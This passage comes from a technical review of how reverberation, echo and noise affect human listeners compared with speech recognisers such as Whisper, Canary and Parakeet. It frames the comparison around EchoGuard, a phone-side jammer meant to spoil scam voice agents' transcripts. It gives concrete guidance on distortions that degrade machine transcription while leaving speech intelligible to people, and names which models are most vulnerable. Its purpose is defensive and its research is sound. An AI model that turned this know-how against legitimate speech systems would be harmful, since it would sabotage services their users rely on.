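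Twenty-two listeners then tried to tell real impulse responses from synthetic ones. They could not when the synthetic tail decayed exponentially, as natural reverberation does, even if it lacked early reflections. They easily identified tails as synthetic when they decayed linearly or ran backwards.

In another experiment, listeners heard three reverberant sounds, two of which came from the same source at different simulated distances, and had to find the odd one out. Traer and McDermott adjusted the natural and unnatural responses to distort the sounds by a similar amount, but people still did consistently better with natural decay. A simple program that compared the three reverberant sounds directly did about equally well with both types of reverberation, so the listeners were probably estimating the original sources. Those sources were unfamiliar synthetic noises, so the experiment did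 not measure how much this ability helps with speech.

*Separating object resonance and room reverberation in impact sounds* reports a similar result for people judging an object's material from the sound it makes when struck. Their judgements were robust to reverberation only when it resembled that of natural environments.

People can also hear unnatural reverberation as a separate sound. When high frequencies died away more slowly than low ones, Traer and McDermott's listeners often heard a moderately reverberant source plus a hiss. An impulse response designed purely to confuse a recogniser need not decay as a room's does, so people may lose the help they get in ordinary reverberation.

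### What survives a phone call

In a room, each ear receives a different mixture of reflections, and listeners use the differences to locate a talker and to separate the voice from noise coming from other directions. A one-channel call removes these differences, even when played through two earphones, because both carry the same signal. The precedence effect then can't help the listener locate the caller within the caller's room, but early reflections should still strengthen the voice, because listeners can combine their energy with the direct sound without directional cues.

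Separating the voice from the room also survives, at least in part. Traer and McDermott deliberately played identical signals to both ears.

Studies disagree on whether people need both ears to adapt to reverberation. Watkins found adaptation at least as strong with one ear as with two. When Brandewie and Zahorik repeated their experiment with one ear, only two of 14 listeners improved. Zahorik has since written that it may be premature to conclude that adaptation needs two ears, partly because the repeat always used the ear facing away from the noise. The task may also explain the discrepancy, because listeners with two ears could use the different directions of speech and noise as well as their experience of the room.

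Beeston and colleagues came closest to the conditions of a call. They played single-channel speech by 20 talkers, changed the talker and the wording from trial to trial, and removed frequencies above a limit between 1 and 4 kilohertz. (A traditional phone line, at 8,000 samples a second, carries nothing above 4 kilohertz.) The test words were "sir", "stir", "spur" and "skur". The impulse response for distant speech had a clarity index of 2 decibels and a late decay equivalent to an RT60 of 0.97 seconds. Listeners frequently confused the test words when only the test word had distant reverberation, but these confusions largely disappeared when the surrounding phrase had the same reverberation. In another experiment, errors fell as the part of the phrase with matching reverberation grew from nothing to half a second.

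Their material had no background noise or telephone coding, and they excluded eight people who scored poorly even with the widest frequency range. Adaptation therefore probably works on a quiet line, but it may not work in noise. Zahorik also lists teleconferencing systems among the open questions, because the device may convey the sound of one room while the listener sits in another. A jammer adds a third source of reverberation if the caller is on speakerphone in a reverberant kitchen. If the energy of two noise-like tails decays as exp(−λt), the energy of their combination follows t × exp(−λt), so it rises before it falls. For two tails with an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, it peaks after 58 milliseconds. Listeners' experience of natural decay may help them less with this combined tail.

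Listeners can use their knowledge of the language over any phone line. It helps them work out a damaged word from the rest of the sentence, and Tsironis and colleagues attribute part of non-native listeners' difficulty to lacking it. This knowledge is less useful for a passcode, because the language offers few clues to the next digit.

### Frames shorter than the room

For the machine side, write X(t, f) for the spectrum of the dry speech in frame t at frequency f. If the impulse response is much shorter than the frame, its effect is approximately a multiplication:

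Y(t, f) ≈ H(f) X(t, f)

Taking logarithms turns this into an addition, log |Y| ≈ log |H| + log |X|. The room's contribution, log |H|, is the same in every frame, so a recogniser can remove it by averaging each frequency band over the recording and subtracting the average. A filter lasting 2 milliseconds, whatever its shape, therefore mostly changes the voice's tonal balance.

Reverberation outlasts the frame many times over, and the approximation fails. Ignoring interactions between overlapping sounds, the energy in a frame becomes a weighted sum over earlier frames:

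|Y(t, f)|² ≈ Σ wₖ(f) |X(t − k, f)|², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

Here wₖ is the energy of the impulse response k frames after its start. The unwanted part of each frame depends on what the speaker has just said, so subtracting a constant no longer removes it.

If reflected energy decays exponentially, the share arriving more than 25 milliseconds after the first reflections is 65% at an RT60 of 0.8 seconds and 32% at an RT60 of 0.3 seconds.

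Early recognisers did badly even in modest reverberation. In 1995 Sandhu and Ghitza tested one that identified individual speech sounds. Its error rate rose from 27.1% to 81.3% in a simulated room with an RT60 of only 250 to 300 milliseconds. Gelfand and Silman's listeners heard single words through one channel in a more reverberant room, with an RT60 of 800 milliseconds. Their error rates rose by far fewer percentage points, from 1.2% to 6.6% for consonants at the beginning of a word and from 5.6% to 15.5% for those at the end. The two tests used different material and are not directly comparable.

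### The modulation transfer function

Reverberation also flattens the rise and fall of loudness, as the table of reverberation times showed earlier. Acousticians call the surviving fraction, at F fluctuations a second, the modulation transfer function, m(F). For any impulse response, it is the magnitude at F of the Fourier transform of the energy, h²(t), divided by the value at zero:

m(F) = |∫ h²(t) exp(−2πiFt) dt| / ∫ h²(t) dt

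For an exponential decay, this reduces to the formula behind that table, m(F) = 1 / √(1 + (2πF × RT60 / 13.8)²). At four fluctuations a second, roughly the syllable rate, m is about 0.88 for an RT60 of 0.3 seconds and 0.57 for 0.8 seconds. Faster changes, such as the gap and burst of a "t", lose more of their depth. At 16 fluctuations a second, m falls to 0.42 and 0.17 for the same two RT60s.

The modulation transfer function is the basis of the Speech Transmission Index, a standard prediction of how intelligible speech will be in a room. It cannot by itself explain why people outperform recognisers, because both receive the same flattened signal. Zahorik proposes that the auditory system estimates this function for a room and then compensates for the flattening, which a computer could in principle also do. In a simulated room with an RT60 of 1.8 seconds, the first second of the impulse response,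 about as long as people take to adapt, was enough to determine the function for all but the slowest fluctuations. People also become better at detecting fluctuations in loudness after spending time in the same simulated room.

### Listeners against recognisers in 1997

Kingsbury and Morgan made the clearest early comparison in *Recognizing Reverberant Speech with RASTA-PLP* (1997), giving people and recognisers the same 657 reverberant recordings. The material suits the problem of scam calls well because it consists of numbers that people had spoken spontaneously over the telephone, such as "nine double oh one eight", sampled 8,000 times a second.

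The researchers modelled the reverberation on a concrete hallway 6.1 metres long, 2.4 high and 1.7 wide. They estimated its reverberation times from a recording made there, which gave 3.1 seconds below 250 hertz, falling to 1.4 seconds above 2,000 hertz. They then made bands of noise decay exponentially at those rates, added simulated early reflections, and set the balance of direct and reflected sound by ear. The direct-to-reverberant ratio was −16 decibels, so the reflections carried about 40 times as much energy as the direct sound.

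Each recogniser used a small neural network to estimate speech sounds and a search program to assemble them into words. PLP (perceptual linear prediction) represents the smoothed spectrum of each 25-millisecond frame. RASTA filters these values over time to remove anything constant, such as the tone of a particular telephone, and J-RASTA also deals with steady noise. The experimental modulation spectrogram emphasises the slow changes associated with syllables. Two other recognisers combined the outputs of two networks. Kingsbury and Morgan trained each network on 875 utterances, either clean or with the hallway's reverberation.

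| Listener or recogniser | Training speech | WER, clean | WER, reverberant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLP | Clean | 17.8% | 71.5% |
| log-RASTA-PLP | Clean | 16.4% | 74.4% |
| J-RASTA-PLP | Clean | 16.9% | 78.9% |
| Modulation spectrogram | Clean | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| PLP with log-RASTA-PLP | Clean | 11.9% | 68.7% |
| PLP with modulation spectrogram | Clean | 13.6% | 64.1% |
| PLP | Reverberant | 73.3% | 50.3% |
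| Modulation spectrogram | Reverberant | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Three people | n/a | Not tested | 6.1% |

Recognisers trained on clean speech had error rates of 64 to 79% on reverberant speech. RASTA processing did slightly worse than plain PLP, as expected from the frame-length argument, because RASTA removes a constant colouring and the hallway's effect was not constant. The PLP recogniser omitted about a third of the words, and the modulation spectrogram reduced these deletions to about a fifth.

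Training on speech with the hallway's reverberation reduced the error rates to between 44 and 50%. However, the PLP recogniser then performed very poorly on clean speech, inserting many words that nobody had said. Each network took 15 frames as input, about 0.2 seconds of sound, while the reverberation lasted well over a second. A vowel spoken half a second earlier could still affect the current frame, but the network's input didn't include the frames in which it was spoken.

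The three listeners made 145, 146 and 153 errors in 2,426 words, under favourable conditions. All were native speakers of American English with no known hearing impairment and considerable experience of phonetic transcription. Before the test, they practised on ten other reverberant recordings and received feedback. During it, they had a list of the possible words, as the recognisers did, and could replay each recording as often as they liked. Someone answering a call from a stranger may be a native speaker with normal hearing, but has none of the other advantages.

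Even so, 6.1% is a high error rate for people choosing from a small known vocabulary. Kingsbury and Morgan did not test the listeners on the clean recordings, but they cite an error rate of 0.105% for people hearing connected digits in another collection. The hallway's reverberation therefore probably hindered people considerably, but it hindered the recognisers of the time much more, which is why it appeals to the designer of a jammer.

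### Reverberation in reverse

The modulation transfer function, m(F), does not capture everything that matters. Reversing an impulse response in time changes the phase of the Fourier transform of h²(t) but not its magnitude, so m(F) stays the same. However, the tail now builds up before each sound instead of dying away after it. *Degradation of speech intelligibility in time-reversed reverberation* (Arai, 2005) observes that people generally do not notice reverberation in conversation, but that it becomes evident when they play a reverberant recording backwards.

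*Time-reversed reverberation yields lower speech recognition rate by human and machine* (Arai, 2013) found that people understood significantly less speech with reversed reverberation than with normal reverberation. The recogniser also did worse with reversed reverberation, though people tolerated longer reverberation better than the recogniser did. The modulation transfer function is therefore an incomplete guide to intelligibility, and a designer cannot rely on it to choose between two artificial effects.

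Adaptation may partly explain why people follow reverberant speech better than recognisers do. Watkins, Raimond and Makin (2011) point out that listeners do not compensate for reversed reverberation, even though it flattens the speech about as much as ordinary reverberation. They suggest that the tails at the ends of sounds are an important cue. Listeners can attribute a tail that follows a sound to the room, but reversed reverberation puts the tail before the sound, which no ordinary room does.

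The recogniser has similar difficulty, which suggests that some of the damage is in the signal itself. The swelling tail of a vowel may cover the consonant before it, even at the start of a word, where consonants normally escape the worst of reverberation.

Reversed reverberation would be a poor choice for a live call. The tail must play before the sound that causes it, so the software has to delay the voice by the length of the tail. A 0.8-second tail would add 0.8 seconds to every reply.

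### What may still apply to large networks

Kingsbury and Morgan's listeners recovered about 94% of the words, so the information was still in the recordings. The same is true of any altered speech that people can understand. A recogniser that fails on such speech does so because of its own limitations, and a better one could succeed.

Each frame still contains traces of earlier sounds, so the frame-length argument is correct about the input. But an encoder that relates frames across a whole recording can learn which traces to discount, much as people do. A streaming recogniser can learn this too, because the sounds that cause the reverberation have already arrived. Brown, Beeston and Palomäki (2012), in *Perceptual compensation for the effects of reverberation on consonant identification*, built a simple form of this compensation into an older type of recogniser, which chose between models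 of reverberant speech based on what came before the test word.

Recognisers' unfamiliarity with reverberation was another large part of the problem in 1997, as the improvement after training on reverberant speech shows. It should matter less for networks trained on vast amounts of varied audio, including recordings from many real rooms. Model size also matters. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), reverberation added 15.5 percentage points to the word error rate of the smallest Whisper model but only 2.31 to that of large-v3. In *FFASR* (2026), the models that began to invent words when strong noise accompanied the reverberation were the smallest ones.

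An impulse response unlike that of any room could still be unfamiliar to a large network. It would also be unfamiliar to people, and Traer and McDermott's results suggest that people would then lose some of their advantage. Finding out which it hinders more would require testing both.

Ashihara, Moriya and Kashino, in *Investigating the Impact of Spectral and Temporal Degradation on End-to-End Automatic Speech* (2021), examined which kinds of damage to speech people and newer recognisers still handle differently. They trained transformers, the type of network Whisper uses, on 211 hours of English talks and 516 hours of Japanese speech. They compared the transformers' results on damaged recordings with published results for human listeners.

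Distorting the timing of speech affected the recognisers much as it affects people. One test cut the speech into short segments and played each backwards. People generally understand this well when the segments last 25 milliseconds and hardly at all when they last around 100, and the recognisers' performance fell in a similar way. It also fell much as people's does when Ashihara and colleagues smoothed out the faster fluctuations in loudness, which is the test of theirs most like reverberation.

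The recognisers did much worse than people when detail across frequencies was removed. In noise-vocoded speech, a few broad bands of noise follow the loudness of the original voice. People understand it almost perfectly with four bands, but the recognisers' accuracy had not fully recovered even with five. They also did worse than people when regular bursts of louder noise replaced half of the speech, although training with added noise and reverberation helped.

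The human figures came from other experiments with different recordings, and none of the tests used reverberation. The networks were small by current standards. Still, reverberation mainly smears speech over time, and people and recognisers differed least on that kind of damage.

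## How much reverberation and echo cost today's recognisers

Ordinary room reverberation adds only a few percentage points to the error rate of a good modern recogniser. The increase is larger when people speak spontaneously or stand far from the microphone, and much larger when there is also background noise. Echo hurts some recognisers far more than others. Almost all of these measurements come from benchmarks that did not test human listeners, so they don't show whether reverberation and echo affect people less.

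### Reverberation without noise

Goswami built *RIR-Mega-Speech* from readings of English audiobooks and about 5,000 simulated impulse responses. Most of the rooms are ordinary, and half of the recordings have an RT60 of 0.36 seconds or less, with a maximum of 1.51 seconds. Goswami ran Whisper small, a mid-sized model, on 1,500 sentences, each in a clean version and a version with reverberation from one randomly chosen room. Reverberation raised the WER from 5.20% to 7.70%. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.50-point increase is fairly narrow, from 2.06 to 2.98, because both versions contain the same sentences.

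An increase in error rate of this size would hardly protect a passcode. If single digits had the same error rates, a recogniser's chance of getting all of a six-digit code right would fall from 73% to 62% on the first attempt, and from 92% to 85% within two attempts. Recognisers probably do better than this on digits because the vocabulary is so small.

The WER rose with reverberation, from about 6% at an RT60 of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. It stayed near the clean level when the DRR was above 10 decibels and rose most steeply below 0. Goswami found that the 25 worst recordings, all with a WER above 50%, mostly came from rooms with both a long decay (an RT60 above 0.8 seconds) and weak direct sound (a DRR below −5 decibels). Goswami listened to eight of these and found that Whisper had confused similar consonants ("bat" became "bad") and dropped unstressed words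 such as "the". Two of the eight also had stumbles or partial words in the correct transcript, so the room was not the only cause of the errors.

An impulse response with an exponential tail, an RT60 of 0.8 seconds and a DRR of −5 decibels has a C50 of about 3 decibels. Listeners in Beeston and colleagues' tests adapted to slightly harsher reverberation, so this is a sensible range to search for a difference between people and recognisers.

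### Model size, and a doubtful error rate

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* compares five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 pairs of clean and reverberant sentences, with no added noise. The WER penalties quoted earlier, 15.5 points for the smallest model and 2.31 for large-v3, are probably not based on word error rates.

| Whisper model | Published WER, clean | Published WER, reverberant | Character error rate, clean | Character error rate, reverberant |
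| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tiny | 54.88% | 70.38% | 3.72% | 7.52% |
| base | 46.50% | 57.94% | 3.08% | 4.88% |
| small | 35.88% | 43.31% | 2.05% | 3.04% |
| medium | 30.06% | 36.00% | 1.90% | 2.38% |
| large-v3 | 29.00% | 31.31% | 3.07% | 4.51% |

A WER of 29% on clean speech is implausible beside a character error rate of 3%, and Whisper small's 35.88% is about seven times what Goswami measured for the same model on clean audiobook speech in *RIR-Mega-Speech*. The scoring program apparently treated each sentence as a single word and marked it wrong if it contained any error. All ten published rates match a whole number of sentences out of 1,600. For example, 29.00% is 464 sentences and 31.31% is 501. An arbitrary percentage with two decimals has about a one-in-six chance of fitting this pattern, so ten matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

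On that reading, reverberation made large-v3 get 37 more sentences wrong out of 1,600, and tiny 248 more. It still affects the smallest model most, but these increases are not comparable with word error rates from other studies. The character error rates are more useful. Reverberation raised them by 3.80 points for tiny, 0.48 for medium and 1.44 for large-v3, so the largest model was not the most robust by this measure. Large-v3 also has a higher character error rate on clean speech than small or medium, perhaps because of a few long invented passages. In one place the paper describes its room responses as measured, and in another as simulated. *RIR-Mega-Speech*, which draws on the same collection, describes them as simulated.

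### Conversation and distance

Audiobook sentences are an easy test. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared read speech with spontaneous conversation in a benchmark called WildASR. They tested seven systems, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 3 Pro and Deepgram's Nova 2. They simulated rooms with RT60s of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds and reported the average over all three. In a separate test, they kept the room constant and placed the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the talker, since greater distance lowers the DRR.

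| English speech, average of seven systems | Read | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original recording | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Reverberation | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Telephone coding, G.711 | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Telephone coding, GSM | 5.2% | 22.9% |

Reverberation lowered recognition accuracy by about 5 points on read speech and 12 on conversation, which is more relevant to phone calls. With the distant microphone, accuracy fell by about 12 points on read speech and 6 on conversation, so a designer can't assume that a penalty measured on one kind of speech applies to another. Telephone coding alone lowered accuracy on read speech by as much as 6 points, so a jammer's clean and altered recordings need to go through the same coding.

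The English results also do not hold for other languages. In conversational speech, reverberation raised the character error rate by 11 points in Chinese, but by 26 in Japanese and 27 in Korean.

Utterances also differ widely around these averages. Tay and colleagues plotted WER against increasing reverberation for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input. The overall WER rose gradually, while the 90th percentile, the WER that the worst tenth of utterances exceed, rose faster. Errors concentrated in some utterances may be enough to spoil parts of a meeting transcript, but a jammer protecting a passcode has to work every time someone says it.

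Two other results from the benchmark affect how a designer should test a jammer. The seven systems had WERs between 39% and 74% on English utterances of fewer than six words with no added distortion. Answers to a scam caller are often this short, so a jammer tested on them could look effective when the recogniser would have failed anyway. Synthetic voices are a convenient source of test sentences, but Whisper large-v3 had a WER of only 3.7% on synthetic child voices, compared with 21.7% on recordings of real children speaking the same words.

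### Furnished rooms and moving talkers

The newer figures from *FFASR*, from September 2026, summarise the 15 leading openly available systems on its leaderboard. Its test recordings are private, so developers cannot have trained on them. Fifteen people, 13 of them non-native speakers of English, read sentences in an echo-free chamber. The researchers then simulated how these recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms, with averages of 0.6 seconds for reverberation time and 4 metres between talker and microphone.

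The mean word error rate (WER) was 4.4% on the dry recordings and 10.1% in the rooms when the speech was at least 14 decibels stronger than the noise. That light noise may account for some of the 5.7-point difference. In the rooms, WERs ranged from 15.1% to 6.7% for the best system, and a jammer would have to work against that system.

Heavily compressed models, including versions of Whisper, matched the others on dry speech but fell furthest behind when the noise was strong. A scam operation that used such a model to save money would be easier to disrupt. Well-trained transducers, a fast type of recogniser suited to live use, lost accuracy more gradually, so a fast recogniser need not have the same weakness.

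In a measured office with RT60s between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds, the mean WER was 29.0%. This is nearly three times the rate in the furnished rooms, although the reverberation times are similar. *FFASR* does not give a noise level for the office recordings, so noise may account for some of the increase. A simulation of the same office gave 27.7%, which supports using simulated rooms for this kind of test, although most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator.

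*FFASR* also tested moving talkers. The simulation updated the impulse response about 16 times a second as the talker followed a path through the room. Movement raised the mean WER by 1.3 points in light noise, 2.7 in moderate noise and 2.2 in strong noise. Changing a jammer's impulse response smoothly during a call therefore probably would not add much error by itself. Abrupt switches between unrelated responses might cause more recognition errors, but they would also interrupt listeners' adaptation.

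### Echo

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025) tested artificial echoes by using the audio program SoX to add one copy of the voice after 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Their settings give the copy roughly a third of the direct voice's amplitude, which makes it about 10 decibels weaker. All four delays are much longer than a recogniser's frame. They also tested room responses from simulated rooms with estimated RT60s of 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds, and from four groups of measured rooms in order of increasing severity.

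Their published tables combine all 12 conditions into a single "spatial acoustics" score. The main table divides each increase in WER by an estimate of how badly the condition damages sound quality, which makes the scores hard to interpret. The detailed table has the same label, but its entries appear to be plain increases in WER. For Canary on accented Spanish, for example, it lists 205, which the text gives as the plain increase, while the adjusted score is 700. The table below shows the plain increases for audiobook speech, alongside the increases caused by noise.

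| Recogniser | Clean WER | Increase with echo and rooms | Increase with background noise | Increase with white noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.9% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Whisper medium | 3.9% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Whisper small | 4.3% | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Whisper tiny | 8.2% | 21.8 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Canary 1B | 1.7% | 9.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6% | 8.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
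| wav2vec 2.0 base | 3.7% | 26.9 | 18.9 | 36.4 |

Canary and Parakeet, both from Nvidia, made fewer than half as many errors as Whisper large-v2 on clean speech, but lost about three times as much accuracy when echo or room reverberation was added. Shah and colleagues also examined the effects individually and found Canary much more sensitive than the two larger Whisper models to both echo and measured room responses. They suspect that Whisper's training data included more film soundtracks, music and speech from varied rooms. A designer who tested an echo only on Canary would overestimate how well it works on Whisper.

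The combined score also gives a rough upper limit on how much these echoes raised Whisper large-v2's WER. Echo makes up a third of the conditions. If all conditions count equally and neither kind of room lowered the WER, the echoes added at most 9 points on average, and that much only if the rooms had no effect. This limit applies to a single, fairly weak echo. The half-amplitude echo described earlier is about 4 decibels stronger, and a train of echoes would cover more of the speech.

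Shah and colleagues estimated quality with software rather than listeners, using PESQ and DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts people's ratings without needing the clean original. PESQ scored the 125-millisecond echo about as low as the third of the benchmark's four levels of everyday noise, while DNSMOS scored it close to the second. PESQ even scored the one-second echo slightly better than the shorter ones. Because the predictions differ this much, only a listening test can establish how much of an echo people will accept.

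### Noise usually costs more

Added noise can raise the error rate far more than a room does. Whisper small had a WER of 8.00% on a 500-sentence subset of *RIR-Mega-Speech* after Goswami equalised the loudness of the reverberant recordings. Adding white noise 10 to 15 decibels weaker than the speech raised it to 30.95%. In *FFASR*, the mean WER was 10.1% in simulated rooms where the noise was at least 14 decibels weaker than the speech, and 41.3% where it was at most 6 decibels weaker or, in some cases, slightly louder.

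Goswami attributes most of the increase to the noise, but did not add the same noise to clean speech. In *Speech Robust Bench*, white noise on otherwise clean audiobook speech raised Whisper small's error rate by an average of 5.4 points over levels of 30, 20, 10 and 0 decibels below the speech. If more noise never reduces errors, the increase at 10 decibels below was at most about 11 points. Goswami's noise was no stronger than that, yet it added 23 points to the error rate on reverberant speech. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies prepared their recordings differently, but it suggests that faint noise combined with reverberation could cause more errors than either distortion alone. People have trouble with that combination too, so a designer should test it on listeners before counting it as an advantage.

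Pohlhausen, Nespoli and Bitzer (2024), in *Long-Term Conversation Analysis*, compared the effects of noise and reverberation while studying how portable devices could record who speaks when without storing recognisable words. They removed detail from the speech in several ways and tested a transformer recogniser on the results, with noise 10, 5 or 0 decibels below the speech, or with reverberation from measured rooms that had RT60s of 0.21, 0.37 and 0.70 seconds. For most methods of removing detail, noise raised the WER more than reverberation did. The ranges were not equally severe, though, because the strongest noise was as loud as the speech, while the most reverberant room was an ordinary lecture room.

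Both distortions did the most damage where the recordings had already lost a lot of detail. Reverberation was worse than noise only when the researchers removed everything above 625 hertz. Telephone speech keeps far more than that, so reverberation won't necessarily be worse than noise on an ordinary call, but the result shows that the ranking can change with the channel.

Which distortion does more harm also depends on the recogniser. In the *Speech Robust Bench* table, echo and room reverberation reduced the accuracy of Canary and Parakeet about three times as much as noise did, whereas wav2vec 2.0 was hurt more by white noise. None of these studies compared the distortions at levels where people understood the speech equally well, so they cannot show which hinders recognisers more relative to people.

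Error rates can be much higher when several kinds of damage occur together. The recent recogniser Qwen3-ASR has an average WER of 35% in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, which counts echo and reverberation as one of seven effects.

### Live transcription and speech detection

A voice agent usually relies on a voice activity detector, a small program that detects when someone is speaking. If the detector mistakes quiet speech for silence and discards it, the recogniser never receives the words. Tests on complete recordings can miss this kind of failure.

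In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictated messages to 11 systems in October and November 2026. On normal speech in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly identical word error rates (WERs) of 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech, their WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%, mainly because Zoom left out 28% of the words. When the researchers ran Whisper large-v3 themselves, its WER on whispered speech was 10.1%. Adding a detector that removed apparent silence before transcription raised it to 51.4%.

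These recordings came from one speaker, and only 16 messages were whispered. A larger collection with 107 speakers showed the same pattern. Four systems lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, and six others lost under 2%. Two systems with the same WER can therefore fail differently. One may get occasional words wrong while the other drops a whole sentence, and only a dropped sentence would reliably remove a dictated code.

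Whispering is a poor guide to the effect of reverberation, however, because it removes vocal-cord vibration, which reverberation leaves in place. Pohlhausen and colleagues found their speech detector relatively robust to noise and reverberation. The more likely error is that a detector mistakes a reverberant tail for continuing speech. At an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, the tail takes 0.4 seconds to fall by 30 decibels, so an agent that waits for the level to drop that far would reply 0.4 seconds later. This could even help a scammer. ViKing, the experimental scam caller, sometimes mistook pauses between digits for the end of an answer, and a tail or an echo would partly fill those pauses.

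A recogniser could also write the last word twice if a long echo, such as one delayed by a second, repeats it after the speaker has stopped. In a dictated code, this would add a digit. The WER figures in *Speech Robust Bench* would include such repeats as insertions but do not show how often they occurred.

Interrupting speech can cause more recognition errors than reverberation or echo. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech. The average WER rose from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation, but by only 2.5 points on read speech. Long stretches without speech can lead recognisers to invent text, which may explain part of the increase on conversation. A live jammer could not copy this method directly, because each inserted burst would delay the rest of the speech, and five bursts of 0.4 seconds would delay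 it by two seconds.

Some voice agents pass sound directly to a language model without first transcribing it. Tay and colleagues point out that such agents can often converse fluently even when a transcript of the same speech contains errors. A high WER from a conventional recogniser therefore does not prove that the agent has misunderstood. To test a jammer against this kind of agent, a designer would have to check whether the agent acts on the right information.

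### Comparisons with people

Few studies test people and current recognisers on the same reverberant recordings. Tay and colleagues came close when they had independent annotators transcribe WildASR samples in random order, with an average error rate of 4.7%. That average covers the whole benchmark, which also includes accents, children's voices, clipped audio and sentences cut off in the middle. It suggests that people find most of the material easy enough, but doesn't show how many words they lost to reverberation. The recognisers' error rate on conversation was 31.9% with reverberation and 19.9% without it, so the room does not account for all of the 31.9%.

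The other benchmarks have no human results by room or echo condition. The closest match in design is still Kingsbury and Morgan's 1997 test, in which people made 6.1% errors on recordings where the recognisers of the time failed. That test does not show how large the gap is for current models, which have far lower error rates in rooms, although none of the averages above comes from a room with reverberation as severe as in the 1997 hallway.

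The small penalties also make it hard to show that an effect harms recognisers more than people. In the earlier example of a listening test, 20 people with 50 keywords each gave a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than Whisper small's whole penalty of 2.5 points in *RIR-Mega-Speech*. A test of that size could not reliably tell whether people had lost less than the machine, even if they had lost nothing. To be useful for protection, an effect would have to be considerably harsher than the average room, and people would have to tolerate it.

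The table lists the main measurements. Changes are in percentage points of WER relative to the undistorted speech, except where noted. A dash means there is no human result for that distortion.

| Distortion | Severity | Recogniser | Change in WER | Human result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated rooms | Median RT60 0.36 s | Whisper small | +2.5 | — | Goswami |
| Simulated rooms, longest decays | RT60 1.0–1.2 s | Whisper small | About +5 | — | Goswami |
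| White noise added to simulated rooms | 10–15 dB below speech | Whisper small | +23 relative to reverberation alone | — | Goswami |
| Simulated rooms, read speech | RT60 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 s | Average of seven systems | +5.3 | — (4.7% errors across the whole benchmark) | Tay and colleagues |
| Simulated rooms, conversation | RT60 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 s | Average of seven systems | +12.0 | — (same) | Tay and colleagues |
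| Distant microphone, read speech | 4, 8 and 16 m | Average of seven systems | +11.7 | — (same) | Tay and colleagues |
| Furnished rooms, light noise | Mean reverberation time 0.6 s; noise at least 14 dB below speech | Average of 15 systems | +5.7 | — | *FFASR* |
| Furnished rooms, strong noise | Same rooms; noise from 6 dB below to 2 dB above speech | Average of 15 systems | +36.9 | — | *FFASR* |
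| Echo and rooms combined | Echo after 125–1,000 ms, about 10 dB weaker; simulated RT60 0.27–1.33 s; measured rooms | Whisper large-v2 | +3.0 | — | Shah and colleagues |
| Echo and rooms combined | Same | Canary 1B | +9.3 | — | Shah and colleagues |
| Measured rooms | RT60 0.21–0.70 s | Transformer trained on audiobooks | Usually smaller than with noise 0–10 dB below speech | — | Pohlhausen and colleagues |

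## Adding room effects without access to the recogniser: EchoGuard

EchoGuard jams speech recognition on live phone calls by adding reverberation and similar natural distortions to the user's voice. Freddie Grabovski, Gilad Gressel and Yisroel Mirsky presented it in June 2025 as part of ASRJam, a system that runs on the user's phone and alters their outgoing voice before a scam caller's voice agent transcribes it. In The Register that month, Thomas Claburn described EchoGuard as universal and zero-query, so it needs neither the words in advance nor any sample of the scammer's transcripts. In the researchers' tests, it spoiled more transcripts than three earlier jammers on almost every recogniser, but it spoiled only 14% of Whisper's transcripts on a collection of audiobook speech.

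### Three changes to the voice

EchoGuard combines reverberation with two other effects, which the researchers call microphone oscillation and transient acoustic attenuation. Claburn describes the first as simulated changes in the microphone's position and the second as a subtle shortening of sounds, but gives no settings for any of the three effects.

The reverberation smears each sound over the ones that follow. Listeners should still understand the speech if the reverberation decays as it would in a real room and doesn't change too often for them to adapt.

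Moving a microphone changes how far the voice travels to reach it. If d(t) is the distance at time t and c is the speed of sound, the direct sound becomes approximately

y(t) = x(t − d(t)/c) / d(t)

If the distance swings between 25 and 35 centimetres once a second, the level rises and falls by 2.9 decibels and the pitch shifts by at most 0.09%, less than a fiftieth of a semitone. Neither change should bother listeners, who are used to people moving the phone as they talk.

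Reflections make the movement matter more. If a reflection from a desk travels 10 centimetres further than the direct sound, it weakens the voice most at around 1,715 hertz. When movement increases the difference to 12 centimetres, the dip falls to about 1,430 hertz, within the range of the formants that distinguish vowels. Subtracting each frequency band's average removes a fixed dip but not a moving one. Even so, movement seems to have little effect on large networks, since moving talkers raised error rates only slightly in *FFASR*.

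Attenuation multiplies the voice by a factor g(t) that briefly falls below one. Halving the amplitude for 30 milliseconds lowers every band of the log-mel spectrum by 6 decibels in a few consecutive frames. A long vowel will remain intelligible, but the burst of a "t" might be lost. A listener can often infer the missing "t" from the rest of a sentence, but can rarely do so in a passcode.

The effects also interact. At a reverberation time (RT60) of 0.8 seconds, reflected sound fades by 75 decibels a second. Weakening a consonant by 6 decibels therefore lowers it relative to the preceding vowel's tail as much as moving it 80 milliseconds earlier would. Combining two mild effects could cause more errors than their separate results suggest, for both people and recognisers.

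### The earlier jammers

Grabovski and colleagues compared EchoGuard with AdvDDoS, Kenku and Kenansville. They considered the other three unsuitable for conversation because the altered speech, though often intelligible, sounds harsh.

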